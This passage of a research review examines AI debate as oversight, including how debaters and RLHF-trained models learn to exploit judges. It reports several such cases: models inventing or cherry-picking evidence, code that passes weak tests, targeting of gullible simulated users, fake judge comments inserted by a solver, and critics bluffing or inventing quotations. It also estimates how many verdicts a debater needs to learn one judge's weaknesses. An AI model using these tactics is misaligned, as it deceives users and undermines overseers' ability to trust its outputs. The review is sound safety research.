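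Liu and colleagues estimated that a manipulative style raised a side's log-odds of winning by 0.37. If only the false side used that style, a judge who was otherwise right 69% of the time would fall to 61%, while one who was otherwise right 90% of the time would fall to 86%. The detective debates may show a larger loss than debates with clearer evidence would, because their judges started near 50%, where the same advantage changes the most verdicts.

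The model can also represent a judge's existing belief. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests treating a biased judge as someone who starts with the wrong probabilities but updates correctly on the evidence. In log-odds, a wrong starting belief adds a fixed amount in favor of one side. If it adds 0.6 in favor of the false side, the judge in the example is right only 55% of the time, even without tailored arguments.

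Adding the effects together doesn't account for the opponent exposing a trick. If the honest debater's objection reduced the false side's F from 0.5 to 0.2, accuracy would recover from 57% to 65%. If the judge held the trick against the dishonest debater, F would be negative, and that debater would have done better without it.

### Whether tailoring helps falsehood more

The closest test of two-sided tailoring is the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues. Giving both debaters a profile of an AI judge made almost no difference to the judge's accuracy, a change of 0.07 log-odds in favour of the truth.

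The detective debates had similar results for general manipulation of people. A manipulative style raised judges' accuracy from about 51% to 60% when the true side used it and lowered it to 43% when the false side did. Each change is roughly 0.35 in log-odds, so manipulation seems to have helped the true and false sides about equally. If so, the effects would cancel out when both sides used it. But no debate had manipulation on both sides, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

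Other evidence suggests that persuasiveness helps the correct side more than the wrong one, at least when an opponent can reply and the judge can check some of the evidence. With the AI judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, extra persuasiveness helped the correct side more in debate but the wrong side more in consultancy, where no opponent replies. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters evolved strategies for winning, but calls this relatively weak evidence that the best possible debaters would be truthful.

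One experiment suggests that the truth might have an advantage partly because false claims are harder to argue for without lying. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI talked with people and argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. When researchers required it to say only true things, its ability to increase belief in the conspiracy fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. The AI still increased belief by 8%, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context, but it reduced belief by 21% when arguing against the theory.

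Those conversations had no opponent. In a debate, an opponent that exposed false statements might have a similar effect to the rule against making them. A misleading selection of true facts would be harder to counter, because the opponent would have to supply the missing context and persuade the judge that it mattered. A debater with knowledge of the judge could choose facts that fitted what the judge already suspected.

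Tailoring is therefore most likely to help the side that the judge already believes, whether that belief is true or false. The average result across many judges could show no effect even if tailoring made judges who started with false beliefs much less accurate.

Researchers could measure T and F separately by giving information about a human judge to neither debater, the honest one, the dishonest one, or both. They would also need to record what each judge believed beforehand. If each person judged one debate, they would need about 430 judges per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 69% to 60%, more than Liu and colleagues had in their whole experiment.

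## Do models learn to exploit their judge during training?

In the detective debates, researchers chose the manipulative styles and wrote them into the arguments. Training might lead a model to adopt such tactics without anyone choosing them. Much of the evidence for this comes from models that argued without an opponent to object.

### Training on approval without an opponent

The mildest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested for it by asking models quiz questions, then asking again with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They also asked for comments on poems and arguments, sometimes adding that the user liked the piece or had written it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, say this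 work provides some evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but that it is unclear how much, because models may already learn it from their pretraining text.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then checked the output each model gave on 250 questions before and after training. Readers had the story and three minutes per answer. Computing students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

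Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task and by 18.3 points in the programming task. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tend to try. The rewards came from models of other people's judgements and, for programs, from two easy tests. The models therefore learned tactics that worked on people in general and required no knowledge of the individual reader.

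A 2026 re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the size of these effects. They found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred words, which left too little to answer the question in about 87% of cases. The model that supplied the rewards received none of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

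They then repeated one of the three training set-ups with a newer model, full stories and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they used the newer model but kept the old omissions, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, reward did not rise while accuracy fell, so the original result seems fragile. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

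This criticism matters more for ordinary RLHF than for debate. Judges in scalable oversight usually can't check an answer, so a reward model that never sees the story is less unrealistic there. But debaters would normally have the facts, while Wen and colleagues' model usually had no way to find the right answer. Training is less likely to teach a model to mislead when the model can earn approval by being right.

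Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger. They say training on users' ratings has already given production systems an incentive to mislead people, and they distinguish this from training on paid annotators' ratings.

### A model that singled out susceptible users

Micah Carroll, who helped write that criticism, also co-led the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which comes closest to showing a model learning to tailor its behaviour to individuals. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and simulated users. Each round of training had four steps:

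1. The model replied to a batch of simulated users.
2. A second model, playing each user, rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down".
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

In the main test of tailoring, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or overspending. Each conversation began with a profile of the user. Some profiles described users who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their habit. The other users were independent and gave such encouragement low ratings.

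Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. It had almost never done this before the training, and the tactic first arose from random variation in its replies.

A profile that calls a user gullible is a strong hint, so Williams and colleagues also tested other clues, this time in a setup where half of the users were susceptible.

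| How susceptible users differed from others | What happened |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the user's message, no profile | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles |
| Faint hints in the message, no profile | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but not after two |
| Nothing at the start of the conversation | 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, against 20% with others |
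| Favourite colour in the profile, red or blue | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles |

The favourite-colour result shows that a clue can help a model if it predicts which replies earn reward, even if it is unrelated to why a person is easy to influence. When users started out identical, the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. Debaters who read a judge's comments between rounds could tell judges apart in the same way.

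Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. An average over many people can hide serious harm to a few. If a debater cut accuracy from 80% to 40% for one judge in 50, average accuracy would fall by only 0.8 percentage points.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Another attempt used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. On a task where the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool, this stopped it from falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

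The experiment involved no real people, no opponents and no questions with right answers. The model also learned to recognise a type of user, which is easier than learning one person's habits. Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer. They make an exception for annotators who converse with the model, as a judge does when questioning debaters.

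Developers may also deliberately give models this kind of information. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that adapt to each user, but warns that such a model would have information about which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person. This warning is about what could happen and is not an experimental result.

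### What changes when a critic can reply

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Radhakrishnan, describes an early attempt to train debaters. According to later researchers, the training did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) has the clearest comparison of training with and without an opponent. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the verdicts instead of a person.

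Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics. In the debate version, the model wrote a solution, and a copy of it acting as critic argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which stayed the same throughout training, then judged the final answer eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

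Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, the solver was inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point difference between training with and without a critic is small and comes from only seven training runs. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain this difference is, because the calculations treat several attempts at one problem as independent.

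The more useful benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they would otherwise have to guess when to stop training.

### Word limits and critics that mislead

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team reports that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The successful runs limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words and penalised it for going over.

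Within the limit, the critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. It also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. In some runs the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because confirming one would lose it the debate. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution and bluffed about errors.

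The researchers call judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A word limit has a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The limit works because the researchers knew the judge favoured length, but if a human judge has a weakness that nobody has noticed, developers won't know what to restrict.

The DeepMind team would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver, so the critic's honesty matters less to them. They would even accept a critic that lies, as long as the solver learns to give better answers.

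In a concurrent experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

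An example with invented numbers shows why the solver could still learn. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 40% and 10%. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 77% to 55%. But a correct solution is still 30 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, so training still rewards correctness. The drop in accuracy matters more if people rely on the verdicts themselves, for instance to decide whether a piece of research is sound.

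The two experiments differed in several ways. According to the DeepMind researchers, Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve from the start, and restricted how much it could reason. DeepMind's problems left its model more to learn. It is unclear which difference mattered most.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by having a model write many solutions and selecting those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this selection made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed the problem, and selecting the critic's most effective criticisms brought no clear further gain. In preliminary DeepMind runs, however, critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than having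 no critic.

The difference may come from the method. Arcadia Alignment selected the best solution to each question separately, so the model couldn't apply what it discovered on one question to the next. In real training, a model can reuse a trick on every question. The DeepMind researchers found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems more fully than gains from training on correct answers. They attribute this to a judge's weaknesses being much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater with a single human judge would benefit from learning a weakness of that judge even if it took many debates to find.

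A critic also helps only if the judge checks what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of debating and judging models, without training the debaters. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. People who defer to a confident critic might judge the same way.

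### Did debaters learn one judge's tastes?

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, provide the most direct evidence on whether debaters adapt to the particular judge that rewards them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, small by current standards, to debate stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had further trained to imitate human judges, using people's verdicts from earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The original debate proposal envisaged a similar AI judge.

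Arnesen and colleagues had the debater write two speeches for the same side at each turn. They estimated how confident the judge would end up in that side after each speech, and trained the debater to favour the speech with the higher estimate. Two rounds of training each added about 7,500 such pairs. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, in the same way produced no such gain.

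They then showed the arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Versions of the debater that won more often with the first judge also won more often with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the consultants had learned what convinced one particular judge, while the debaters had learned arguments that work more generally.

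Changes in how the models quoted the story also fit this explanation. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from it than at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech was already quoted in their first. Repetition may be a poor tactic against an opponent who presents new evidence.

The correlation is good evidence that the debaters' gains did not depend heavily on one judge's quirks. But it can't rule out general manipulation, because a trick that works on both judges would transfer just as well. The two judges also came from the same company and may share weaknesses.

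The judge was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers but couldn't see each other's speeches, compared with 77% for debate, so the opponent's rebuttals did not seem to be what kept the debaters honest. Arnesen and colleagues think the main benefits came from seeing evidence for both answers and comparing them directly. If so, an opponent with better evidence may protect a judge without identifying any manipulative tactics.

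### How many verdicts it takes to learn one person

None of these experiments trained debaters on one person's verdicts. A calculation can illustrate how much judging that might take. Suppose a debater wins 50% of the time before a particular judge with an ordinary style, and 58.6% of the time with another style. This is the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured in the detective debates. The number of verdicts needed for each style is roughly

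n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With win rates of 0.5 and 0.586, the formula requires about 520 verdicts per style. At half an hour per debate, comparing the two styles would take one person 13 weeks of full-time judging.

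Stronger preferences are much cheaper to detect:

| Win rate with the new style | Verdicts per style | Judging time for both styles |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 520 | 13 weeks |
| 70% | 90 | Just over 2 weeks |
| 90% | 17 | About 2 days |

A debater could therefore learn a judge's most extreme habits quickly, but would need far longer to learn slight preferences. In an earlier example, 200 debates were enough to try 100 kinds of error, but that example assumed the judge made those errors very consistently.

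The figure of 520 is only a rough guide to training. A training algorithm changes the model slightly after each batch of verdicts, so it can begin to favour a style before the evidence is statistically significant. A debater that varies several styles independently can also learn about all of them from the same verdicts, and a judge who reports a probability gives more information than one who only names a winner. But real debates differ in difficulty and the opponent changes its tactics too, which makes a style's effect harder to detect.

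Pooling verdicts from many judges makes their shared weaknesses easy to learn. If 100 people judge 11 debates each, their 1,100 verdicts are enough to detect an 8.6-point weakness that they all share. But 11 verdicts from one person would show almost nothing about that person's weaker preferences. A debater needs richer information to learn those, such as the judge's writing or questions.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests how richer information could help a debater exploit its judge. Suppose one judge in 20 is especially impressed by jargon, and such judges tend to reveal this in their first question. A pool of about 21,000 verdicts would include roughly 1,040 from them, enough for the debater to learn the pattern. It could then use jargon with any new judge who asked such a question, even if the judge's history were hidden.

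Collecting 21,000 human verdicts at half an hour each would take more than 10,000 hours. An AI imitation of the human judges could replace them only if it reproduced the differences between types of judge as well as the average verdict.

### Whether laboratories train this way

No AI laboratory is publicly known to have trained a released model on debates judged by people, though one may have done so without disclosing it, since laboratories reveal little about their training. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, training on tasks without automatic checks currently relies largely on experts' labels and AI ratings. Arcadia Alignment found limited published work that used debate as a training reward at all.

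The DeepMind team doesn't expect people to judge most debates in future either. In its post, the team notes that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which is far too long for people to judge quickly. The team expects current AI systems to judge the training of their successors, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. Debaters would then mostly learn the weaknesses of an AI judge. An individual's tastes could still matter if the same few auditors decided which debaters to keep.
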